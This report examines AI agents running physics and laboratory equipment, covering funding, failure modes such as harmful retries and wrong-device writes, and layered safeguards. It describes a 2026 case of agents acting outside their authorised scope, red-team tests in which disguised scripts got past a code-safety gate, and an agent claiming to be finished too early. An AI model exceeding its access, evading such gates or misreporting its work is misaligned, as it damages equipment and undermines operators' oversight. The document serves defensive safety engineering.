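FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support. The Genesis Mission's consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to around 70 in November.

Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to give scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to its research tools. Access began with AI co-scientist, a group of agents that proposes hypotheses and research plans (Kohli and Lue, 2025, *Google DeepMind & DOE Partner on Genesis*). Tools for designing algorithms, studying genomes and forecasting weather were to follow in early 2026.

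In July 2026, OpenAI promised $4 million in access to Codex, its coding agent, for about 2,000 researchers, or roughly $2,000 each (*Advancing the next era of national science*, 2026). It promised another $3 million for two large research campaigns. One would look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and practical pressures. The other would try to separate problems that AI can already help solve with existing knowledge from those that "still require evidence from the physical world".

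Most of these tools help with reading, programming and forming hypotheses. None of the commitments listed above is for running an instrument, although Osprey shows that a laboratory can use a coding agent in a control-room system. If AI produces hypotheses faster than experimenters can test them, more teams will compete for the same beam time. Faster control would then matter more than it does in the invented study, where measurement takes up only a small part of the total time.

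#### One year on

By November 2026, the programme had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) also gives a total of 297 projects for the first year. The department's October announcement included 12 larger, second-phase awards worth $159 million in total.

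Two of the 12 projects directly concern running accelerators. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes one that will bring MOAT's accelerator assistant to more facilities. In the other, Northeastern University will build an assistant to tune a separator at the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams in Michigan, which should free hundreds of research hours a year. Hours freed are a more useful target than a hundredfold speed-up because the facility can check them against its own records. On a machine that ran for 4,000 hours a year, 300 extra hours would increase running time by 7.5%.

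Gil says that funding limits what the programme can do, although FedScoop reports that around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. In late November, Congress had still not passed its budget for 2027. Both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis work.

Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that critics find the programme hard to reconcile with cuts to science agencies. The president's 2027 budget request would cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. In an interview for *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the Genesis funding but worried about the proposed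 cut. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis.

Such cuts could cancel the time AI saves. If a facility lost a tenth of its running hours, each remaining hour would have to yield 11% more to keep total results the same.

### Doubts about speed as the aim

Du and colleagues at the Advanced Photon Source (APS) are concerned that routine work, such as calibration and data handling, takes up more of scientists' attention as instruments become more complicated. Freeing that attention matters more to them than taking more measurements per hour.

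They also expect agents to preserve knowledge. Scientists would teach an agent an instrument's procedures and exceptions, and the agent could later explain them to new users. But Argyriou warns that as the people who understand these instruments best retire, their successors may learn to use the AI without learning the physics behind it. There might then be nobody able to correct or extend the system. Argyriou still wants facilities to adopt AI, with training that maintains human skills. Du and colleagues would have experts review any lesson before it enters the shared store, which protects the quality of the record but does not by itself train a successor.

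A sharper criticism appeared in the American magazine Big Think. TechRider's *Ce este Misiunea Genesis?* summarises the article, which says machine learning has succeeded at particular tasks, such as finding planets around other stars or picking out important data in particle physics. The article objects to presenting AI as a universal solution, because generative models can introduce errors where older methods would have given the right answer. Finding such an error and repeating the work also takes time.

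### Measuring a whole facility

Hellert and colleagues do not compare availability, number of experiments or publications at the ALS before and after it started using the agent. The tuning times from ARES are for one task on one accelerator, and QuEra's recovery times come from a single test laser. None of these results can show how much more physics a facility does in a year with AI control.

Comparing a facility's output before and after it adopts AI agents could mislead. The APS recently rebuilt its storage ring, and the ALS will soon be upgraded. Brighter X-rays would increase output at either facility with or without agents. New detectors and measurement methods have the same effect. Argyriou cites an X-ray imaging method at the Swiss Light Source that collects data 170 times faster.

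A controlled trial would avoid most of this problem. Whenever the beam failed, for example, a computer could decide at random whether operators might use the agent, and the facility would record the time to recovery. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

n = 16 (SD/δ)²

interruptions, where SD is the standard deviation of the recovery time and δ is the difference to be detected. Suppose that recovery takes two hours on average, with a standard deviation of two hours. To detect a halving, the trial would need 64 interruptions in each group, or 128 in all. To detect a cut of a quarter, it would need 512. The light source in the earlier example has nearly 100 interruptions a year, so the larger trial would take more than five years there. Eight similar facilities, the number that now have Osprey, could finish it together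 in about eight months.

A facility could test how much time an agent saves by introducing it at one beamline after another, in random order, and comparing the beamlines that have it with those still waiting. It would measure usable datasets per scheduled hour, the share of experiments that answered their original question, and the staff time spent checking and correcting the agent. It would also have to count abandoned attempts, because an agent that succeeds on the third try has also used the time spent on the first two.

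Publications would be the slowest measure to collect, since a paper may appear years after the beam time, and the hardest to interpret. Argyriou doubts that papers in leading journals are still a sufficient measure of a facility's success. Researchers running a trial could instead follow each experiment from approved proposal to accepted result. Reviewers who did not know whether the team had used an agent could then judge how well the result answered the question.

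## Errors and failures on real equipment

A single mistake can lose a facility more time than an AI agent saves. At the Advanced Light Source (ALS), an agent saved one physicist several hours of preparation. Hellert and colleagues estimate that a beam interruption there disrupts more than 40 beamlines for 30 minutes to several hours. That is a loss of at least 20 beamline-hours, or 120 if recovery takes three hours. They warn that one incorrect magnet setting or mistuned radio-frequency parameter can cause extended downtime, beam loss or hardware damage.

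### What a bad command can damage

The damage a beam can do depends largely on how much energy it stores. In a ring, this is

E = I × (L/c) × V

where I is the beam current, L the length of the ring, c the speed of light and V the voltage that would give each particle its energy. Take a light source about the size of the ALS, with half an ampere of electrons at 1.9 billion volts in a 200-metre ring. Its beam stores about 630 joules, enough for limited damage to a sensitive part. The Large Hadron Collider stores 362 megajoules in each beam, mainly because its particles have about 3,700 times as much energy and its ring is more than 130 times as long. That would be enough to melt more than half a tonne of copper.

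In a tokamak, the danger comes from the plasma's heat and electric current. During a disruption, most of the heat can reach the wall within milliseconds. If a plasma lost one megajoule in two milliseconds, for example, the average power would be 500 megawatts. The plasma current then collapses, which drives other currents through the metal vessel and exerts large forces on it.

A small tokamak can survive many disruptions, as EXL-50U has. Larger machines are more vulnerable because plasma volume grows faster than wall area. Doubling every dimension of a tokamak at the same plasma pressure would give it eight times the heat but only four times the wall area, so each square metre would have to absorb twice as much energy.

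### Bad readings and unfamiliar conditions

A feedback loop responds to a sensor's reading, which may differ from the true state of the machine. If a beam monitor reads 0.5 mm too high, a controller that removes all steady error will bring the reading to zero and leave the beam 0.5 mm too low, while the operator's screen shows a centred beam.

A frozen sensor is dangerous because the controller keeps correcting for the same reading. If the sensor sticks at an error of 0.2 mm and the controller corrects half the error in each cycle, it moves the beam 0.1 mm per cycle. At ten cycles a second, the beam drifts 1 mm per second until it reaches a limit or triggers a shutdown.

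The DIII-D shape controller is the most likely documented case of a constant offset. Its developers suspected one in the magnetic readings when the X-point ended up far from its target.

Neural networks make a different kind of error under conditions outside their training data, because they return an answer for any input. For example, a network might learn from data at magnet currents of 100 to 120 amperes, where the field rises in proportion to the current. At 150 amperes, the magnet's iron core may be close to saturation, so the field rises much less than the network predicts. The network's output may not indicate that it is less reliable there.

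The tearing predictor failed twice at DIII-D, both times at a lower plasma current, though it also lacked the measurements it needed. Differences between a simulator and the real machine can cause similar errors even when the operating conditions look familiar.

### The wrong device and the second controller

A command can be valid and still go to the wrong device. If an agent confuses two magnets with similar names, a range check will miss the error when the new current is allowed for both. The electron-microscope agent at Berkeley Lab made this kind of error when it rotated the scan instead of the sample.

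Correcting in the wrong direction is especially harmful in a feedback loop. If the controller moves the beam the wrong way by half the measured error, each step multiplies the error by 1.5 instead of halving it. A 1 mm error grows to about 11 mm after six steps.

Two programs that each work correctly alone can also interfere with each other, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose two feedback loops read the same beam monitor, and each applies a correction of 1.2 times the error. With one loop running, the error is multiplied by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 at each step and soon disappears. With both running, it is multiplied by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so a 1 mm error becomes −1.4, then 2.0, −2.7 and 3.8 mm.

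Slower programs can overwrite each other's work. An agent might read a magnet current of 100 amperes and decide to raise it by 2 amperes. While the agent is preparing the command, an operator sets the magnet to 105 amperes to correct a fault. The agent then writes 102 and undoes most of the correction. Staff at the Advanced Photon Source have had no such trouble in practice, but few of their agents can change settings.

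In 2026, AI agents being tested acted on real computer systems outside their authorised scope. One such incident, mentioned by noze, involved OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. At a networked facility, such an agent might reach equipment unrelated to its task.

### When a retry makes things worse

Computer programs often repeat a command when they receive no clear reply. This is safe if the command specifies a final state, such as "move to 10 mm", because a motor already at 10 mm will stay there. Repeating a command that specifies a change, such as "move by 10 mm", is unsafe because if the motor moved but its reply was lost, it will move another 10 mm. Repeating a measurement can also do harm, since a second X-ray scan doubles the sample's radiation dose.

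The clearest published example of a harmful retry comes from outside physics, at the biotechnology company Genentech. Researchers there used Claude to automate a standard measurement of protein concentration in one of the pilots of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), the common interface between agents and instruments. The measurement required a robotic arm, a plate reader and a liquid handler, which transfers small volumes of liquid between wells in a plate.

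Anthropic reports that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that errors caused by foaming samples were physical failures, not software bugs. According to noze, the agent was looking for the best pipetting speed for water and for a thicker protein solution. Bubbles in the protein solution changed the volume that the machine drew up and interfered with its level sensors. When the machine reported an error, the agent retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and produced more bubbles.

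The researchers told the agent to move to a clean well and mix less. It followed this advice for the rest of the run, and they saved the advice as a reusable skill. The agent settled on flow rates of about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which Genentech's specialists considered reasonable.

In the same pilot, the agent recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip or to detect liquid. Whether a retry helps depends on what the failed attempt did to the equipment or sample, and an error code may not show that. At an accelerator, for example, if a magnet's power supply shut down because its cooling had failed, each restart would heat it further.

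*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, attributes such mistakes to language models being better with words than at understanding physical processes. It argues that the models lack the sense of physical limits that researchers gain through training and experience. The Genentech pilot fits that account, as does QuEra's finding that Claude could not diagnose faults in laser hardware. But once the Genentech agent was given the physical explanation, it used it successfully, so at least part of the problem was missing information.

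### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately caused faults to see how another MHS system would react. Their set-up, also outside physics, measured how a response changes with a substance's concentration. Anthropic describes an agent that coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces.

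According to noze, the team tested six conditions:

- a missing plate;
- a rotated plate;
- a busy plate reader;
- a disconnected camera;
- a device that did not respond;
- an active emergency stop.

The system blocked all six before any device moved. A rotated plate is a useful test because every sample is in the wrong place, even though the plate is present and the machines may all be working. At a beamline, a sample mounted the wrong way round would cause the same kind of error.

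All six faults were present before the run began, so an initial check could find them. The foaming at Genentech began during the work, so no initial check would have revealed it. The Carnegie Mellon result is therefore better evidence about starting safely than about responding to faults during a run. noze also calls six a small sample. Even if the six faults were a random selection of those the laboratory will meet, six successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

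The instruments' interfaces also made it harder to confirm what had happened. The robotic arm ran commands from files that a scheduler picked up from a folder, and the plate reader worked only through its on-screen controls. An agent that leaves a file in the folder may get no immediate sign that the arm has moved, and so may repeat the command. Checking the cameras or the arm's actual position before a retry would reduce that risk.

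### Success without a check

A device may reply "done" when it has only accepted the command, so QuEra's recovery script checked the laser's wavelength before reporting success.

Tuning software can also report a result that the machine will not reproduce. On the ARES accelerator, returning to the best setting did not bring back quite the same beam because of hysteresis. A program that reported the best reading in its log without measuring again would have given the operators the wrong figure.

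Noise adds a bias in the same direction. Suppose a program tries 50 equally good settings, and each reading has a random error of 2%. On average, the highest reading will be about 4.5% above the true value, because the program has picked the reading with the largest upward error. A fresh measurement at that setting doesn't have this bias.

An experiment can go wrong even when every instrument works properly. In another MHS pilot, the company Tetsuwan Scientific measured the precision of 9,143 liquid transfers. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that about a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating near the edges of the plates rather than from the transfers themselves. The company had to redesign the procedure, for example by randomising the order of the transfers.

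Drift can mislead a physics experiment in the same way. In the ALS scan, each device moved through its range of gaps and back over about six minutes. If the beam had grown by 0.5% a minute for some unrelated reason, the first and last readings, taken at the same gap, would have differed by almost 3%. That would have looked like the hysteresis the physicists were testing for. Repeating the readings with the gap held still would distinguish drift from hysteresis.

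*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems design such checks themselves. A model plans its own experiments in simulated versions of real laboratories, with no real equipment at risk, and receives results that mostly come from real laboratory data. The best model averaged below 50 points out of 100. The most common experimental error by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was accepting an explanation without a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. The model also lost points on decisions it had stated in full before the experiment, so a person reviewing the plan might have caught some of the mistakes.

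### Judgment in chemistry laboratories

Other tests show models pictures of a laboratory and measure whether they recognise hazards and choose sensible actions. These tests mostly cover chemical hazards, such as spills and dangerous mixtures, so the scores do not carry over directly to accelerators or tokamaks. But the tests also measure whether a model can interpret a physical situation, which an agent at a beamline needs to do too.

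*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 164 tasks based on US workplace-safety rules. A robot's cameras photographed the tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Some questions were multiple-choice. In the open tasks, the model had to identify the dangers, explain the risk and give a safe sequence of actions. For the most dangerous requests, the right response was to refuse.

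| | Multiple-choice score | Open safety score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 |

GPT-4o was only about three points behind GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions but 12 points behind on the open tasks. Sun and colleagues report an average drop of 32.0% across the models from the multiple-choice questions to the open tasks. A multiple-choice question lists the possible dangers, but a model monitoring a real bench has to identify them without a list. A laboratory that chose a model by its multiple-choice score could therefore overestimate how safely the model would act.

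*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 756 questions from organic chemistry and materials science. Each question combined a description of the experiment so far with evidence such as a photograph, spectrum or instrument screen. The model had to judge what was happening or what to do next. Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%, with Claude Opus 4.7 first and GPT-5.5 second at 43.6%. Answers could earn partial credit, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

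The models did worst on steps that follow a chemical reaction, such as separating and purifying the product, where they averaged 34.9%. Questions about these steps often depend on what someone did earlier. Experts who examined the errors of the three best models found that the models mainly misread the evidence or chose actions that conflicted with it.

People found the questions difficult too. On a subset of 100 questions, five participants with or working toward a PhD averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31.0% for five undergraduates. With so few people, the 2.2-point gap between the PhD group and the best model is not good evidence of a real difference.

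Li and colleagues also gave the models the wrong pictures for those 100 questions, and the average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models clearly used the images, but they still earned about half their original score with the wrong ones, presumably by making plausible guesses from the text. At a beamline, an agent given an image of the wrong sample might likewise propose a reasonable-sounding scan, and an operator would have trouble spotting the mistake from the proposal alone.

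### What a clean record can prove

Small error rates at each step make long procedures fail often. If each of 50 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds only about 60% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Checking each step helps a great deal. If software detects nine out of ten failures in the 99% case and retries each of those steps once, the chance of completing all 50 steps rises to about 95%. This assumes that a retry does no harm and is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which was not true of the foaming samples at Genentech.

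Errors on real equipment are often correlated. If an agent has the wrong name for a magnet, it may repeat the mistake in every step that uses the magnet. Most failures are harmless because the program stops or the operator notices. A facility therefore needs separate figures for tasks that fail and tasks that cause harm.

Harmful events should be much rarer, so measuring their rate takes many more runs. If a system completes 300 independent runs without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% per run, at 95% confidence.

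At a rate of 1%, an agent that does 1,000 jobs a year would cause about ten harmful events. If each interrupted the beam at the ALS for half an hour, the beamlines would lose a combined total of at least 200 hours. One harmful event in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%.

To show that fewer than 0.1% of runs cause harm, a team would need about 3,000 runs without harm. If each run took an hour, like the ALS scan, they would take up more than half of a 5,000-hour annual schedule. The tests would also have to resemble later use, because repeating one scan would reveal little about how an agent responds to a broken sensor. Switching to a new language model could also make the earlier results out of date.

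How a team counts human help also affects the result. The Genentech run ended with reasonable settings, so a count of completed tasks might record it as a success even though people had to correct the agent. When a camera at Tetsuwan detected bubbles in a tube, the system recovered partly by sending messages that asked a person to carry a plate to a centrifuge and back. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes that Anthropic's account omits this person. The essay recommends publishing every trial, including excluded ones, with the type of each failure and the human help required. It also recommends reporting results separately for conflicting commands and for decisions based on out-of-date readings.

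The essay argues that agents should be compared with the way a laboratory works now, including its delays and mistakes. An agent that trips a machine once in 500 tasks could be an improvement if people trip it once in 200. To find out, a facility would have to record its operators' errors on the same tasks.

### Damage to equipment

Published trials are a poor basis for estimating how often AI damages physics equipment. Hellert and colleagues mention no damage from the ALS experiment, and neither noze nor *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes any in the MHS pilots. The Bayesian optimiser caused power-supply glitches on ARES, but these were not lasting damage.

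These are only a few projects, and the people who ran them chose what to publish, so their reports don't rule out damage at other laboratories. Damage caused by an AI system might also be hard to identify in a facility's own records, because a maintenance log can show that a power supply failed without showing which program sent its last command.

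## Who authorises an action and what blocks a harmful one

To find out what damaged a power supply, a facility has to know which program sent the last command, who approved it and what could have stopped it. The answers differ widely between systems, and the table compares the main ones on the four questions about autonomy.

| System | Sets the goal | Makes the plan | Approves each write | Can stop it |
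|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN at DIII-D | Researchers | Networks and fixed rules | No one; software limits apply | Automatic protection during a shot, people between shots |
| Bayesian tuning of accelerators | People choose the score and ranges | Algorithm | No one; the ranges apply | Operator between trials; interlocks |
| Accelerator Assistant, ALS | User | Language model; user can edit | Operator | Operator; interlocks |
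| Osprey at the APS | User | Agent, with tested routines for writes | Software checks; human approval depends on settings | Operator; interlocks |
| Nanoprobe agent, APS | User | Agent, with ready-made scans | No separate approval reported | Operator |
| AutoPILOT, APS | User | Agent, from plans that staff wrote | User | User, through the Queue Server |
| Trapped-ion agent | Physicists | Agent | Safety filter, or a person for sensitive actions | Filter, before a script runs; operator |
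| QuEra laser tuning | Engineers | Agent | No one, unless the agent asks | Engineers; software restores old settings |
| Tennant's proposed accelerator | People set strategy | AI | AI; people confirm major decisions | People; interlocks |

People set the overall goal for every system in the table. The systems differ most in who approves a write, and much of that difference depends on how much each program can change. A tuning algorithm can run without approval for each trial because it adjusts a short list of settings within fixed ranges. The agent at the ALS can generate new code for thousands of variables, so the laboratory has an operator approve its writes.

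### One bad command and seven safeguards

Suppose a physicist asks an agent to raise the current in a light source's quadrupole magnet by 2 amperes, from 100 to 102. The agent misreads the request and prepares an increase of 20 amperes, which would push part of the beam into the pipe wall. Du and colleagues recommend several independent barriers between such a mistake and the equipment.

The agent might have only a high-level tool that measures how the beam responds to a magnet and accepts changes of up to 3 amperes. That tool would reject the 20-ampere change, but it would still make a 2-ampere change to the wrong magnet. Many facilities also keep a general write tool for diagnosis and setup. If the agent uses that tool, the high-level tool's limit does not apply.

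An allowlist would block a write to a vacuum valve or any other device outside the agent's task, but it would allow the command to the quadrupole because the quadrupole is part of the task.

The next safeguards are limits on each value. A range check accepts 120 amperes because operators sometimes need this magnet anywhere between 80 and 130. A limit of 5 amperes per step would refuse the command, but four steps of 5 amperes would each pass. A cap on commands per minute would slow that sequence and give someone time to notice it. Limits on single values also miss harmful combinations, such as two magnets that are each within range but together steer the beam into the wall. Du and colleagues therefore want the control software to block forbidden combinations of states as well.

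A lock on the magnet lets only one program or person change it at a time. It would stop the agent from overwriting an operator's correction, but it doesn't prevent mistakes by whoever holds the lock. The lock also has to expire safely if its holder crashes, and operators need a way to cancel it.

A person who remembers asking for a small change would probably reject "120 A" on an approval screen, but might well approve 102 A for a neighbouring magnet with a similar name.

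All these checks fail if the agent's code opens its own connection to the control system. An EPICS gateway, a separate program on the network between the agent's computer and the control system, guards against this. It can make every process variable read-only except the few that a task requires. Du and colleagues consider it the most robust place to separate reading from writing, because no change to the agent's code can remove it. But if the gateway permits writes to the quadrupole without checking their values, it will let through a setting of 120 amperes. A 2023 post on the EPICS mailing list recommends similar permissions for machine-learning code, set separately for each person, group and workstation, though its author asks whether they are totally secure.

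The machine protection system is the last barrier. Loss monitors detect the stray beam and trigger a shutdown, which protects the equipment but interrupts every beamline. The system would not respond to a 2-ampere change on the wrong magnet if the change only made the beam slightly larger. That command could pass all seven safeguards, and the error would show up only in a later measurement of the beam.

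Extra checks help less when they share a source of error. If the tool and the control software both read their limits from the same file, and someone has typed 1,300 amperes there instead of 130, both will accept a dangerous current.

### Why instructions are not a safety boundary

Du and colleagues reject telling the agent "never change a magnet by more than 5 amperes" as a safeguard, because the model may misinterpret the instruction or apply it wrongly. An instruction would be much simpler, but they treat an agent as a fallible operator, and the instruction depends on the same model whose mistakes it is meant to prevent.

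A model that followed the 5-ampere rule in 99.9% of the cases where it mattered would still break it about ten times in 10,000 such cases. An agent also reads logbooks and error messages, and misleading text in them could affect how it applies its instructions. A few lines of ordinary code that compare two numbers give the same answer every time. The code can contain a mistake, but engineers can read it and test it at the limit, and it does not change when the laboratory switches to a new language model.

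Du and colleagues therefore want physical limits enforced in the device's own software or in the control system wherever possible, and otherwise in the tool's code. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the equipment. Prompts and skills remain useful for explaining a procedure.

Another option is to withhold dangerous tools from an agent. APEXA, an APS assistant for analysing X-ray diffraction from crystalline materials, divides 60 tools among five specialist agents. The agent that moves motors has no tool for making destructive changes to files, so it cannot make such changes through a misunderstanding. Du and colleagues call this "safety-by-construction rather than safety-by-prompting".

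The same principle applies to the computer the agent runs on. Under the APS recommendations, code an agent writes runs in a restricted account that can read the experiment's input files but write only to designated folders. Passwords should stay inside the services that need them. Without these restrictions, an agent limited to one beamline in the control system might still damage data or reach other equipment through the network.

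### The Queue Server's single slot

Bluesky's Queue Server provides a lock at many APS beamlines. Its RunEngine carries out measurement plans and can do only one thing at a time. BAIT MCP, which connects agents to the Queue Server, uses this restriction to keep an agent from disturbing a scan.

BAIT MCP submits device reads as background tasks, so an agent can check a motor's position during a scan. It submits device changes to the single slot that also runs scans, and the Queue Server refuses a change while a scan occupies that slot. The agent does not need to know that a scan is in progress or remember a rule about it.

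This interlock covers only commands that pass through the RunEngine. The Queue Server cannot detect or block an operator moving a motor with manual controls or a second program writing directly to EPICS. BAIT MCP assumes that the Queue Server is the only controller of the instrument. Du and colleagues describe this as Bluesky's normal way of working, but a beamline has to enforce it, for example with a lock in the control system.

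The slot is also free between scans, so if a scientist runs two scans to compare them, an agent could change the detector settings in between. The Queue Server would accept the change because it has no record that the two scans belong together.

BAIT MCP has no approval step of its own, so its commands for setting a device and running a plan take effect at once. The developers left approval to the harness because the harness is what the user sees, and because separate approval rules in every tool server might contradict one another. Du and colleagues state that a harness without an approval step will move equipment without anyone reviewing the command.

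A tool server can therefore be safe with one harness and unsafe with another. AutoPILOT provides the missing review step by drafting a command that the user checks before it joins the queue. A laboratory that connected a general coding agent to the same tool server would have to add an equivalent step itself. A tool server could reduce this risk by refusing writes until the harness supplied proof of approval, much as the trapped-ion system does.

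### Osprey's checks on a write

Osprey has its approval step in the platform. Osprey's *Architecture Overview* follows a request to "bump" a steering magnet by 0.5 amperes. A helper agent finds the magnet's process variable, and the main agent reads its current value, 1.2 amperes. The agent then asks to write 1.7 amperes, and three checks follow:

1. A master switch blocks every write if the laboratory has not enabled writing.
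2. A limits check compares the value with the minimum, maximum and largest permitted step for that variable.
3. An approval check asks the operator, who accepts or rejects the write.

According to Osprey's guide *Add a Connector*, the master switch is off by default. A laboratory can also use the list of limits as an allowlist, blocking every variable that is not on it. Reads and writes can go through separate EPICS gateways. After a write, the software can wait for the control system's confirmation, which takes up to about 10 milliseconds, or compare the measured value with the request, which takes 50 to 100 milliseconds. The quicker method is the default, but the guide recommends the slower one for critical settings.

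The approval message in the example shows the new value but not the old one. If another operator had raised the magnet to 1.5 amperes while the message waited, approving 1.7 would add only 0.2 amperes instead of the 0.5 that the first operator wanted. Rereading the magnet's current just before changing it would catch this. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a particular device, change and set of conditions, and rechecking all three before the command runs.

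The master switch also applies to code that the agent writes, but the limits check in the second step applies only to the dedicated write tool. Osprey checks limits again in the connector, the program that communicates with the control system, so a script that writes through the connector is subject to the same limits. A script that opened its own connection might avoid them, and the laboratory would then depend on its gateway. Osprey's *Control System Integration*, an earlier guide, describes a search of generated code for text that looks like a control command, which helps determine when the software asks for approval. The search can miss a command in an unfamiliar form.

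Each laboratory also chooses how strict the approval check is. Osprey can be set to require a person's approval every time, never require it, or use a "selective" mode, which the documentation explains as "ask Claude to decide". In selective mode, the language model that prepared a command also decides whether a person needs to see it. If the model has confused two magnets, the same error may lead it to classify a dangerous write as routine.

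### A gate for code that an agent writes

The trapped-ion experiments go furthest in letting an agent write its own control code. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety gate between the agent and ARTIQ, an open control system that times laser pulses to the nanosecond. In this experiment, physicists at Duke University hold a calcium ion and a molecular ion in electric fields and control them with lasers. Bad code could damage the apparatus or release the ions.

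The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, can communicate only with a program called the safety filter. The filter forwards a request only if it comes with a digital permit for that exact request, so changing even one number in a script requires a new permit. A permit from the automatic review works only once.

Before issuing a permit automatically, the filter searches the script for forbidden kinds of code and then runs it in a simulator on a separate computer. The simulator lists every operation the script would perform, such as setting a laser's frequency or a voltage, and the filter compares each one with the limits for the device involved. No language model takes part in the decision.

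| Request from the agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Script with every operation within its limits | Automatic permit |
| Any value outside its limit | Blocked |
| Device for which no one has set limits | Blocked until a person reviews it |
| Simulator unavailable | Blocked until a person reviews it |
| Instrument outside the simulation | Needs a permit from a person |
| Valve that admits oxygen | Always refused |
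| Oven that supplies atoms | No connection exists |

People also approve actions with serious consequences, such as switching off the field that holds the ions. An approval can cover a fixed number of uses, and an operator can revoke it.

The simulation has an important blind spot. It assumes that the light detector always counts zero photons, so it follows only one path through a script that reacts to measurements. A script might raise a laser's power only after the detector registers light, and the simulated run would never include that step. Checking every path soon becomes impossible. If each measurement has two possible outcomes, the number of paths after n measurements is

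N = 2ⁿ

Twenty measurements give more than a million paths through a script, so the filter rejects scripts in which it detects a decision based on a measurement. This did not affect the experiment's calibrations, because their operations were all fixed in advance.

#### Calibrations and attempts to break the gate

Under these rules, the agent built five calibration procedures, from cooling the ions to measuring how long a quantum state survives. It needed the operator's advice on one, a cooling procedure. When the operator asked for a faster version, the agent shortened that procedure from about 80 milliseconds to 19, with similar results.

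The next task was harder. Mains electricity produced a magnetic field that varied 60 times a second and disturbed the ion. The agent measured the disturbance and programmed another instrument to cancel it. This correction extended the quantum signal's lifetime from about 180 microseconds to about 1,480. Timing each measurement to the same point in the mains cycle gave almost the same result without the correction, which supports the conclusion that the agent had cancelled the field.

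The operator had to redirect the agent repeatedly during this task. Several times, the agent said it had finished when a different approach would have worked better. When Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the individual questions in a fresh conversation, it answered them correctly. They suggest that a long conversation makes the model stick to its first approach, though their evidence comes from one series of experiments. The gate could not have helped, because it checks whether a script is within the equipment's limits, not whether the experiment makes sense.

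The team also tried to defeat the gate on a second ion experiment, at the University of Maryland. They ran 1,932 test scripts and about 250 other tests on the live control hardware, without trapped ions. The gate rejected every script that openly commanded a value beyond its limit, and no permit worked twice or for a different request. The gate also approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in the set. If future scripts resemble those, the rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5%.

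Some deliberately disguised scripts got through. A search for forbidden code cannot recognise every way of writing the same operation, the simulator does not reproduce every feature of the devices, and the review did not cover one way of running files. The team plans to close that route and to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code. The gate would then sometimes reject harmless scripts because their code is not on the list, which is safer than letting harmful ones through.

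Wang and colleagues designed the gate for an agent that makes honest mistakes. In their recorded tests, every script that evaded it used indirect code that the agent's normal calibrations did not contain. They have not yet run the system unattended long enough to measure how often such code appears by accident.

The gate's protection also depends on the people who configure it. It cannot correct a limit that someone set too high, and it does not check undeclared devices whose commands never appear as a recognisable operation in the simulation. The filter stores its approval of each script to avoid simulating identical ones again. If an operator later tightens a limit, the old approval remains valid until the operator deletes it.

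### When people cannot approve every action

Human approval works best for rare decisions whose consequences a person can understand. The insertion-device scan at the ALS involved 60 gap settings per device, or about 600 for ten devices. At ten seconds each, approving them separately would have taken 100 minutes, longer than the scan. The operator instead approved the script that contained them. This was a reasonable way to save time, but it required the operator to find any error by reading code, which is harder than noticing a wrong number in a single command.

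Frequent requests also weaken an operator's attention. Suppose an operator is asked to approve 50 writes a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A harmful request would then arrive about once every 20 working days. If the operator rejects nine out of ten harmful requests at first, but only half after months of routine approvals, five times as many get through. A facility could measure this decline by occasionally inserting harmless test requests that contain an obvious error and counting how many its operators reject.

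The person who approves a command must also know enough to judge it. An ALS operator knows the storage ring, but a visiting scientist may be using a beamline for the first time. If that scientist both requests an action and approves the agent's draft, the approval confirms the scientist's intent but adds little knowledge of the instrument.

Waiting for approval also has drawbacks. The agent at QuEra sometimes stopped overnight because no one was there to permit a slightly risky action. On an accelerator that drifts, a correction may be out of date by the time someone approves it.

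*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long chain and recommends asking for their approval at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent or review its actions in batches. A facility can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

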